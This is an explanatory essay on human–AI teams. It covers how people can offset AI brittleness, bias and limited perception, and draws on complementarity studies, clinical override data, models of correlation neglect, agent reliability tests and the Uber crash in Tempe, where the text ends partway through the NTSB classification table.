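# Human–AI teams: how people can make up for AI's brittleness, hidden bias and limits of perception and prediction

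## What a human–AI team is

A human–AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other to complete a task. A doctor and the image-analysis software that helps read scans can form such a team, and so can a drone crew and the program that does some of the flying. For some forty years, researchers have studied how people work with automated machines in cockpits, factories, control rooms and hospitals. The study of human–AI teams grew out of that work.

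Organisations pair people with AI partly for speed, since software can process far more data than any person, and partly because AI fails in ways a person might catch. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) explains the second reason in detail. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, produced the report for the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory wanted to know what research it needed before it built AI into future operations. A committee of 11 began work in May 2021 and had nine months to finish, so the report describes the AI of 2021.

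### Interdependence

The members of a team are interdependent, unlike a person and a good tool. The National Academies committee pointed out that an infantry soldier relies on a gun, a helmet and a map, but none of these is a teammate, because none has abilities that interlock with the soldier's or shares an understanding of the task. The committee also ruled out a group of people who report to the same officer and receive separate orders. They may all serve one mission, but none of them has to adjust to the others. The group would still not be a team if a machine replaced one of them.

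Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, used a sheet of music to explain how working in a team differs from working alone. The notes are the same in a solo and a duet, but the duet adds work because each player has to follow the other and adjust. They named three properties that make this possible. Observability means each party can see what it needs to know about the other's state. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's next actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence the other, whether by an order or just a warning. For example, a pilot needs to see what the autopilot is doing, and a really good autopilot would also need some information about what the pilot has noticed. Machines in 2019 mostly lacked that information.

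The literature is imprecise about how much interdependence a team needs. Quandt (2023), in *'Human-AI Teaming'*, a review of the National Academies report, complained that the committee never defined the term. Quandt argued that an assigned role is not enough, since a person who sits at a station and follows instructions without knowing the common goal has a role and contributes to the result but isn't part of a team. Quandt's own standard is that each member must be aware of its task, aware that the others are aware of theirs, and so on without end. This is demanding, and many human crews probably work together without meeting it.

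Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, looked instead at what researchers had called human-AI teams. Examples included a person and a face-recognition system that together control entry to a building, and two people and an AI on an aerial photography mission. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 papers into five types of team, and doubted that lessons from one type carry over to another. They borrowed their categories from the psychology of human teams, which has four grades of interdependence. In pooled work, members contribute without interacting. In sequential work, one member must act before the next can. In reciprocal work, members go back and forth two at a time, and in intensive work everyone interacts at once. People who report separately to their officer are doing roughly pooled work, so they count as a team under the psychologists' scheme but not under the committee's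 definition.

Human–AI teams are probably better defined by degree than by a sharp boundary. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, place AI systems on a spectrum from static tools, whose recommendations people accept or ignore, to partners that adjust their suggestions in response to what people do. Software that gives a nurse a risk score before the nurse decides on treatment is near the tool end. The decision still depends on both, and an error by either can make it wrong, so it is worth asking whether the nurse catches the software's mistakes. The definition by O'Neill and colleagues, quoted in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, also requires the people to recognise the AI as a team member. Under that definition, the same software could be a teammate for one nurse and a tool for another on the same ward,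 depending on how each nurse sees it.

### Who does what

A person may supervise an AI aide, which means setting the goals, monitoring the work and correcting the AI when the work goes wrong.

A person and an AI may also work as peers. The National Academies committee described an experiment in which two people and a program formed a crew to control a remotely piloted aircraft. The program could exchange messages with the people in a restricted form of ordinary language, but it did not anticipate what they would need to know. They had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. The people then adopted the program's way of working, and the whole crew's coordination broke down.

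The AI may also limit what the person can do. The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) describes a system on F-16 fighters that monitors for an impending crash into the ground and projects escape paths. It takes the controls at the last possible instant and returns them once the wings are level. The Air Force classed this as full autonomy, but in practice it limits the consequences of a pilot's mistake.

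These roles can change during a mission. The Air Force wanted control of a function, or of an entire vehicle, to pass back and forth between airman and machine as circumstances changed. The National Academies committee held that even when people and AI work as peers, a person should generally be in charge, because people bear the legal and moral responsibility and perform better when they stay engaged.

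### The dispute over the word "team"

Not everyone accepts this vocabulary. In *Human-Centered AI*, a talk to the committee's workshop, Ben Shneiderman (2021) suggested calling such machines supertools, active appliances or "tele-bots" (devices that a person controls from a distance). Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has long argued that a design can combine a high degree of automation with a high degree of human control.

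Shneiderman gave the reasons at greater length in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the book that followed. When makers present a machine as a teammate, users expect more than it can do and end up misled and disappointed. Presenting it that way also blurs responsibility, since no legal system holds a computer liable. Designers who have a human teammate in mind also tend to copy human abilities and neglect what computers do better. One group, for example, had its rescue robot describe the scene to the operator in text messages, when the video would have shown more, and faster. Shneiderman meant the warning for people who build computers, and did not mind if users called theirs teammates.

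The National Academies committee considered the objection but kept the word "team". It conceded that the AI of the day fell well short of a good teammate, but saw value in spelling out what a good one would have to do. Team members need not be human. The armed forces have long worked with birds, dogs and sea mammals, and after an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescuers worked with drones and with search dogs, which did not need to search the way a person does. The committee added that more capable machines need more coordination, and that calling people and AI a team does not make them equal in ability, responsibility or authority. It also advised against giving AI human-like features because they mislead people.

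Both sides want a person in charge and distrust machines that imitate people. They still disagree about whether calling a machine a "teammate" leads designers to make it imitate people or to build in the coordination they would otherwise forget. Johnson and Vera give the example of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The first model bumped around the room at random. A later one maps the room, reports what it has cleaned, shows how long the job will take and lets the owner schedule it. The later model is observable, predictable and directable, and it is also the kind of household appliance Shneiderman recommends, so designers can apparently arrive at such a design whether they think of the machine as a teammate or an appliance.

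The worry about users is harder to dismiss. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports that people bring social expectations to AI even where these fit badly, and points out that calling an AI a teammate does not show that the person and the AI will perform well together. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, objects that the word "collaboration" hides the human labour that goes into making AI. Bruni et al., who build such systems, called the choice between tool and teammate "quite sterile" and proposed "sidekick" instead. Shneiderman had already listed that word among the appealing images that designers may fail to live up to.

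### Four weaknesses, and what people were to add

The National Academies committee named four weaknesses of AI that gave people a place in the team.

- Brittleness is good performance in familiar conditions that breaks down in conditions for which nobody built or trained the system. A route planner that learned from ordinary traffic may go on recommending the usual road after a flood has cut it.
- Perceptual limits are failures to register the input correctly, above all in noisy surroundings. A camera system that finds trucks reliably in daylight may miss one in smoke. The committee counted trouble with ordinary language here too.
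- Hidden bias is a systematic error in an AI's output that neither its developers nor its users have noticed. A diagnostic program that learned mostly from men's records may miss a disease in women, and a good overall score can conceal it.
- The lack of a causal model is the lack of a representation of what brings about what, which would let one predict the effect of an action or a change. A program may learn that patients on a certain drug die more often without any way to tell whether the drug kills them or doctors give it to the sickest.

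Machine-learning systems can use patterns to predict future events as long as the conditions behind those patterns hold. Prediction becomes difficult when somebody intervenes or the world changes. The committee overstated the last point when it wrote that these systems cannot predict future events at all because they only recognise patterns.

The committee concluded from the four weaknesses that AI would remain inadequate "for the foreseeable future" at recognising and operating in most novel situations, so people would have to keep doing substantial parts of certain tasks. It did not say how long that period would last, and it noted that its list of weaknesses would probably change.

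AI can do much more than it could in 2021. Gonzalez and colleagues note that early systems could only automate routine tasks, while today's can act with more autonomy and adapt as they work. As of December 2026, AI models converse fluently, work as agents alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, which suggests they can handle at least some new situations. A list of weaknesses drawn up for the systems of 2021 therefore can't be assumed to apply today. Each of the four weaknesses may have shrunk, become limited to rarer cases or stayed the same, and we need new tests to find out which.

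In 2015, before the National Academies committee drew up its list, the US Air Force credited people with keeping the "big picture" in mind, reading the context of a situation, improvising, and handling unfamiliar cases by analogy with familiar ones. Much of this is called common sense. Airmen would also set the machine's goals and supply knowledge from outside the bounds of its design. The committee gave people the key decisions and the job of replanning when circumstances change. More recently, Gonzalez and colleagues gave a similar account, in which people bring contextual understanding, intuition and ethical reasoning, and can be held responsible for the outcome.

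Responsibility differs from these other contributions because it does not depend on the person outperforming the machine. Context, common sense and judgement in unfamiliar cases justify including a person only where the person has more of them than the machine, and progress in AI can erode that lead. A surgeon is responsible for an operation whether or not the software would have chosen better. The need for someone to be accountable can therefore justify keeping people in the team however well AI performs on benchmarks, but it does not ensure that they will improve the decisions.

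For that, the National Academies committee set four conditions. People commonly assume that a human–AI team will do better than either the human or the AI alone, a result that researchers call complementarity. In the committee's judgement it will not, unless the people can:

1. understand and predict what the AI does;
2. trust it to the right degree;
3. make accurate decisions with its input;
4. control it in good time.

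A supervisor must predict the AI well enough to know when to check it closely, and trust it enough to use its good advice but not so much that they stop checking. They must also resist bad advice, which can skew even an attentive person's decisions, and override the AI while there is still time to act. All four conditions concern what the person can do, so a more accurate AI does not by itself satisfy any of them. The committee had reason to be wary, because three decades of research had found people poor at monitoring complex automation. In 2026, Gonzalez and colleagues still described the evidence for complementarity as mixed.

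## When a team does better than its best member

Complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, means that the team does better than either member alone. Augmentation is a lower standard that requires only that the human do better with AI than alone. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70% of diagnoses right, a program working alone gets 85%, and the doctor using the program gets 80%. The program has augmented the doctor, but patients would get fewer wrong diagnoses from the program alone.

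Augmentation is a sensible standard when the AI cannot be left to do the job alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, point out that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, and then the practical question is whether the AI helps the person who has to decide. But the claim that people make up for AI's weaknesses implies that the team also beats the AI alone, because the person removes more errors than they add. A manufacturer can truthfully advertise that doctors perform better with its software without knowing whether the two together outperform the software alone.

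### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. These papers reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes (measured differences in performance). The participants included doctors, students and online crowdworkers.

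Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average, with a slight correction for small samples. If people average 70 points without AI and 75 with it, and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

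On average, the teams did better than the human alone (augmentation), with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than roughly 74% of people without it. But the teams did worse on average than the human or AI alone, whichever was stronger, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), so the experiments did not find complementarity overall.

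That average combines gains and losses. Teams did better than either member alone when the human outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). People also gained most from AI when the AI was stronger (g = 0.74 compared with the human alone), even though the AI tended to do better still without them.

One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, though their data could not test this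 directly.

The bird result does show that the participants were selective. Suppose people follow the AI in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of who is right. The team's accuracy is then a weighted average of the people's accuracy and the AI's. If they follow it half the time, 81% and 73% give 77%. An average can't exceed the higher of the two numbers, so a team that reaches 90% must have followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

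Researchers had put much effort into having the AI explain its advice or state its confidence, but neither made a significant difference, whereas the type of task made a statistically significant one. Teams did worse than their best member when they chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to do better when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). However, the gain on creative tasks was based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, described creative teams as often better than the human or the AI alone, a stronger claim than that result supports.

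In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input. Only three experiments divided the task in advance so that the person and the AI each did the part they were better at. Their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on (g = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87).

The experiments are old by the standards of this field. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so if the reversal still holds, adding a person now lowers accuracy in more kinds of decision than it did in 2023. That is far from certain, because results varied enormously between experiments, the researchers could explain only part of the variation, and laboratory tasks may not resemble the way organisations use AI. The figure of −0.23 therefore can't predict how a team in a particular hospital will perform. Looking at individual decisions helps explain why one team succeeds and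 another fails.

### Who prevails in a disagreement

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, did this for seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. Each of these three answers can be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. The table gives the counts for two of the studies. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with a simulated AI, whose answers the researchers had prepared. In the other, 21 endoscopists used a real AI tool to diagnose lesions of the colon and rectum from video clips.

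| Human's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
| right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |
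| **Total** | | | **1,548** | **10,580** |

Campagner and colleagues define two conditions for cases where the human and the AI disagree. Human correction holds if the AI is wrong more often than right when the final decision follows the human. Algorithmic correction holds if the human is wrong more often than right when the final decision follows the AI.

Together, these two conditions guarantee complementarity, as long as the team always keeps an answer that both parties agree on. The team gives the AI's answer when the two agree and when the person gives way, so its score can differ from the AI's only when the person overrides the AI. Each correct override puts the team one case ahead of the AI, and each mistaken one puts it one case behind, so the team beats the AI if correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones. The same reasoning with the roles swapped shows that algorithmic correction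 makes the team beat the person. Conversely, a team that keeps shared answers and beats both parties must satisfy both conditions.

In the knee MRI study, human correction failed. The radiologists overrode the AI rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, a net loss of 36 correct answers. They also abandoned a correct answer they shared with the AI 11 times and a wrong one once, which lost another 10. The team therefore got 1,196 cases right (77%), while the AI alone got 1,242 (80%). Algorithmic correction worked, since the radiologists switched to the AI's answer rightly 46 times and wrongly 21 times. Even after the 10 losses on shared answers, the team got 15 more cases right than the radiologists had in their first answers (76%).

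At least one team member was right in 1,465 cases, so a team that settled every disagreement correctly would have scored about 95%. The two disagreed in 507 cases and did no better than a coin toss, getting 248 right.

Either the endoscopist or the AI was right in fewer cases here, only 87%. Yet endoscopists working with the AI were right in 80% of cases, against 77% for endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI alone. They overrode the AI rightly 954 times and wrongly 251 times. They switched to its answer rightly 827 times and wrongly 540 times.

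The difference lies in how well each group could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When radiologists disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 91% of the time if it was right and 84% if it was wrong. The endoscopists kept theirs 64% of the time if it was right and 23% if it was wrong.

All seven studies fit the reversal that Vaccaro and colleagues found. The next table gives accuracies in per cent, then how many times clinicians were right and wrong to override the AI.

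| Study | Human | AI | Team | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73 | 83 | 78 | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | 78 | 81 | 80 | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 494 | 345 |
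| Colorectal endoscopy | 77 | 73 | 80 | 954 | 251 |

The team beat both the clinicians and the AI in the last three studies, where the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the four where the AI was more accurate, the team fell between the two. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. But by their own counts, the clinicians in those four studies kept their own answer in between 68% and 87% of disagreements, so they were hardly deferring. A simpler explanation is that when the AI is more accurate, the person is wrong in most disagreements, so someone who is not very selective about overriding it will do more harm than good.

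Seven studies is a small sample, and they were not chosen to be representative. Five used a simulated AI. The largest gain, in spinal X-rays, is based on only 288 decisions. The arithmetic of overrides holds for any study, but these seven would be weak evidence for the link with relative accuracy if the meta-analysis had not found it too.

A person has good reason to override a machine in what psychologists call a "broken leg" case. The term goes back to Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians with statistical formulas in a 1954 book. A formula may predict quite reliably that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Campagner and colleagues apply the term to any case where the human is right and the AI is wrong. Such cases were common in the knee study, where the AI made 306 errors and the radiologist's first answer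 was right in 223 of them. But the person in Meehl's example knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks, and knows that it is decisive. The radiologists may often have been right without any such fact, which would explain why they overrode the AI almost as readily when they were wrong.

### Advice that repeats what people already know

Agreement can mislead people as well. If a colleague confirms your opinion after reading the same newspaper article, you learn very little, though you may feel more certain. AI advice often rests on facts the human already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this situation mathematically. Information overlap is the share of the AI's information that the human already has. Correlation neglect is treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it rests on facts the human has already counted.

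In the model, a person estimates some quantity, such as the price of a house, from three sources: general background knowledge, their own facts about the case, and the AI's estimate. Each source has a precision, which is higher the more accurate the source is. Call the three precisions p, h and a, call their sum T, and let λ be the overlap. A person who neglects the correlation completely, but otherwise weighs every source correctly, has an expected squared error of

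1/T + 2λa/T²

The first term is the error they would have if all the AI's facts were new to them. The second is the penalty for overlap, which is zero when λ is zero. The error is 1/(p + h) for the human alone and 1/(p + a) for the AI alone.

An imaginary estate agent knows 20 facts about a house. The agent's general knowledge of local prices has a precision of 1, and the 20 facts together also have a precision of 1, so the agent's error is 1/2, or 0.5. An AI has 10 facts of the same quality, which together have a precision of 0.5. Its error is 1/1.5, or 0.667, so the agent is the better valuer. When the two work together, T is 2.5.

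Suppose first that the agent already knows nine of the AI's ten facts, so λ is 0.9. The error with AI is 1/2.5 + (2 × 0.9 × 0.5)/6.25 = 0.4 + 0.144 = 0.544. The advice increases the agent's error because the agent counts the nine familiar facts twice.

If the agent knows only two of the ten facts, λ is 0.2. The error with AI falls to 0.4 + 0.032 = 0.432, which is lower than the error of either the agent or the AI alone. The team achieves this complementarity even though the AI's accuracy has not changed.

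An agent who allowed for the overlap perfectly would have an error of 0.498 in the high-overlap case and 0.430 in the low-overlap one. Correlation neglect adds almost no error when most of the advice is new. When most of it is old, even perfect use of the advice would barely reduce the error, and correlation neglect makes the error larger than it would be with no advice.

Amin and colleagues show that even a weak AI helps when the overlap is below one half. Above that, a weak AI does harm, and improving it can at first increase the harm. In the estate agent's high-overlap case, the error grows as the AI's precision rises to about 0.57, then starts to fall.

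In this model, if the AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, the AI eventually does better alone than the team does. In the low-overlap case, this happens when the AI is about three times as precise as the agent. The agent still knows things that the AI does not, but by then double counting reduces the team's accuracy more than this extra knowledge improves it. People become dispensable in the model because they make errors when combining the two sources, since a person who combined them perfectly would never make the team worse than the AI alone.

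*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by the same six researchers, applies a version of the model to real data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone, then saw a response from one of two AI models from 2024 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, a large augmentation. Workers with the stronger model, GPT-4o, reached 85%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88%. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the team scored 80% and the AI alone 79%, a gap too small to show which was better.

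MIT announced the study on 30 November 2026 in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), which opens with the problem of double counting. Even a very capable assistant will not help people who fail to realise that it is repeating what they already know. This follows from the mathematics, but the ChatBench workers' main failing was distrust. They gave the AI's information roughly a quarter of the weight it deserved. Double counting was not what held them back, as Kong and colleagues estimated an overlap of only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect but could not show how much partial neglect there was.

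Kong and colleagues then simulated using a formula to settle the disagreements, based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on each question. The formula followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers. This raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 points, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, a weaker AI, the formula did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The workers could read the AI's reasoning and judge whether it made sense, and with Llama this apparently helped more than well-calibrated trust.

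Trusting the AI less can sometimes help, though, because someone who counts the same facts twice does less damage if they also discount its advice. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) reports that the researchers therefore see some distrust as useful when the person's and the AI's information overlaps heavily. They suggest an interface, which has not yet been shown to work, that warns users when the AI is likely to be repeating their own reasoning and encourages them to rely on it more when it is not.

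The researchers plan to study radiology next. It should be a harder test, since the radiologist and the software look at the same image, and earlier trials of AI with radiologists were disappointing (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, 2025). We can learn little about such work from ChatBench, because its workers were not experts, and people who know little about physics share little of an AI's knowledge of it.

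People and AI can also make the same mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction in forecasting and social science. This matters most when someone does not know how good the AI is, as with a new model or a new kind of question. Byun and Wilder proved that if the person's and the AI's errors run in opposite directions, and the AI's answers have at least some known connection with the truth, a cautious person can always gain by giving the AI a little weight. If the errors run in the same direction, the gain is guaranteed only if the AI is good enough, or the person poor enough, to make up for it. Telling the models to look for factors that others might have missed made the errors less alike but did not reliably remove the problem.

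Mixed teams are attractive because people and AI make different errors. In 2022, Steyvers and colleagues proposed a way to combine a person's confidence with an AI's. According to Byun and Wilder, Steyvers's team worked out when a person and an AI together will outperform a group of people or a group of AI models. Their theory assumes that the quality of each party is known, which is reasonable for a fixed task with a long record but much less so for a newly released model.

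Amin and colleagues conclude that developers should train AI to supply what people miss, as do Byun and Wilder. Most developers aim for overall accuracy instead, which makes sense because an accurate AI is useful to anybody, including those who want it to work without a human. An AI built to fill the gaps of one group of users may suit another group badly.

It is unclear how much developers can control overlap. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, as long as the AI uses the same pool of information, because it picks up familiar and unfamiliar facts in the same proportion. New sensors or new kinds of data would change the overlap. But GPT-4o and Llama differed in their overlap with the same kind of worker on the same questions, so overlap evidently depends on the model as well as the field.

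### A score that comes too late

All these calculations require someone to know the right answers. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise this as an objection to the whole idea of complementarity, since it can be calculated only afterwards. A radiologist who disagrees with the software cannot look up who is right when making the diagnosis.

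The score also compares a team only with its own members. If they are right 40% and 45% of the time on their own, a team that is right half the time achieves complementarity, but it is too unreliable for diagnosis. A team with a good overall result may still do worse than the AI alone for some group of patients. The score leaves out the extra resources a team uses, so a gain of one percentage point counts as complementarity even if every case takes twice as long.

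Ferrario and colleagues propose keeping the concept and treating past complementarity as evidence about a procedure. They draw on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A patient cannot check a diagnosis, but can reasonably ask whether this way of combining doctor and software has a good record. If it has repeatedly done better than either the doctor or the software alone, the patient has a reason to accept its results.

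Doing better than its best member is not a conclusive reason to think a team's procedure is reliable, and a procedure can be reliable without it. No team could beat an AI that never made a mistake, yet a doctor who simply accepted that AI's answers would be part of a perfectly reliable process. Ferrario and colleagues therefore ask for other evidence too, such as evidence that the system works for different groups of patients and that its users have learned how it tends to fail.

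This is a good answer for a procedure that stays the same, but a weaker one for AI products that change every few months. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists were four points more accurate than the AI, and a new version of the AI could easily reverse that. The old record would then be a poor guide to the new team, because in all seven clinical studies the team beat both the clinicians and the AI only when the clinicians were more accurate than the AI.

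A hospital can learn more if, along with the final score, it records the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer, the final decision and the diagnosis that later proved correct. It can then count the right and wrong overrides, as in the knee study, and notice when an update to the AI changes the balance between them. The drawback is that doctors have to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which takes extra time on every case.

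## Brittleness and the handover to a person

By counting right and wrong overrides, a hospital learns how its software has handled cases so far. That record is a poor guide to how brittle software will perform in conditions it wasn't built or trained for. The National Academies committee attributed such breakdowns to over-generalising, in which the system keeps doing what worked before even though a new kind of situation calls for different behaviour. A system that learns on the job has the same problem for a while, because learning takes time, repeated experience and feedback on its decisions.

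### Brittleness, error and inconsistency

A system can have a high error rate without being brittle. For example, a program might handle 100 kinds of refund request for an airline and always get the same 40 wrong. The airline can find out which 40 those are and give them to staff.

An inconsistent program might also be right 60% of the time, but it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others with every kind of request. The airline therefore can't tell in advance which requests the program will get wrong, though it can detect the inconsistency by running the same request several times.

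A brittle program might answer 95% of requests to an airline correctly for a year, then drop to 30% when the airline changes its fare rules. Rerunning a failed request gives the same wrong answer, and no one could have predicted the drop from the year's results.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure these properties separately. For consistency, they run each task several times and score it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. The inaccurate refund program would score 1 and the inconsistent one 0.04. For robustness, they divide accuracy in changed conditions by accuracy in normal ones, with a maximum of 1. The brittle program would score 0.32. A program that gets 40% right both before and after the change would score 1, even though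 it would be too inaccurate for an airline to use.

### How AI agents cope with changed conditions

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The 165 tasks from GAIA involve searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier checks had found errors in the other 24.

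Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats and data field names.

Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well. They had more trouble with reworded requests, even when the meaning stayed the same, as when a customer asks to "end my plan" rather than "cancel my subscription". The newest models generally handled rewording a little better, but models still differed widely.

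Overall reliability rose only slightly over two years of releases, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Agents may still be less brittle than they were in 2024, because the overall score also includes consistency. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so much of the remaining unreliability is inconsistency.

The tests were also fairly gentle. A database that returns its columns in a different order is a small change compared with a flood or a new law, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only some of the changes an agent may face. Their results show that recent agents can handle many small disturbances, but not how agents perform in the truly novel situations that worried the National Academies committee.

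Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can succeed on 90% of its tasks, fail unpredictably on the rest, and still be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work before it takes effect. Without that review, the same agent may be unacceptable. But reviewing everything takes time, so designers look for ways to send people only the cases that need them.

### Choosing which cases to hand over

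The simplest way to deal with an AI's brittleness is to limit the conditions in which it may operate. Engineers of driverless cars call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident investigators' report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, lists the limits Uber had set for its test cars there. The cars could drive by day or night at up to 45 mph on streets Uber had mapped in advance, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow.

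The software enforced the map limit by not starting on unmapped streets and by sounding an alert before the car left the mapped area, but the person in the driver's seat had to keep to the weather limits. Operating limits work well if designers can name the dangerous condition beforehand and either the machine or a person can reliably detect it, but they don't protect against dangers nobody anticipated.

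Even within its limits, an AI can pass individual cases to a person, which researchers call deferral. The oldest method is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow developed in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. The machine abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a handover.

Suppose a car's software has to judge whether the lane ahead is open, and a mistake is 20 times as bad as a call to remote staff. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1, a call counts as a loss of 0.05. When the software is 98% confident, the expected loss from relying on it is 0.02, which is less than the loss from a call, so the software should decide. At 90% confidence the expected loss is 0.10, so it should call. The break-even point is 95%.

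Chow's rule ignores how accurate the person is. A more recent method, learning to defer, hands a case to the person when their chance of being right, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the AI's. Say the software is 90% confident, and a remote worker with a clear camera view would be right 99% of the time. A 5-point penalty for asking leaves 94%, so the software should hand over. If mud on the lens cuts the worker's accuracy to 92%, only 87% is left and the software should decide. Chow's rule would have handed over in both cases. To estimate the person's chances, the system learns from past cases that include both the person's answer and the correct one.

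Both methods fail when the AI is confidently wrong. Suppose workers have closed the lane with an unfamiliar arrangement of cones. The software is 99% confident that the lane is open, although in closures like this it is right only 40% of the time. Chow's rule lets it drive on because 99% is above the threshold. Learning to defer also keeps the case with the software, because even a person who never made a mistake would score only 95% after the penalty for calling. Since the software's true accuracy is 40%, it should have handed over to anyone who would score higher than that after the penalty.

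A deferral system, which decides when to ask a person for help, could learn that the software is overconfident around cones, but only if its past cases include similar closures. Software is brittle in cases its training did not cover, so the deferral system is likely to be weak in the same cases.

Handing tasks to a person when the AI's confidence is low works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Rabanser and colleagues call this discrimination and distinguish it from calibration, which means that an AI's confidence matches its success rate. An AI that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't show which tasks a person should take over.

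Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved in the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So confidence thresholds are probably more useful for structured work than for open-ended research. Rabanser and colleagues asked for the agent's confidence only after it had finished the task. At that point, a low score can still flag a doubtful report before anyone reads it, but it can't stop a refund the agent has already issued.

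### The crash in Tempe

Driverless cars are a harder test, because they keep meeting situations that no designer planned for. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was within its operating limits, on a dry, mapped street and at a permitted speed. An operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the software and take over in an emergency.

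The NTSB reconstructed what the software had registered.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
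| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around her |
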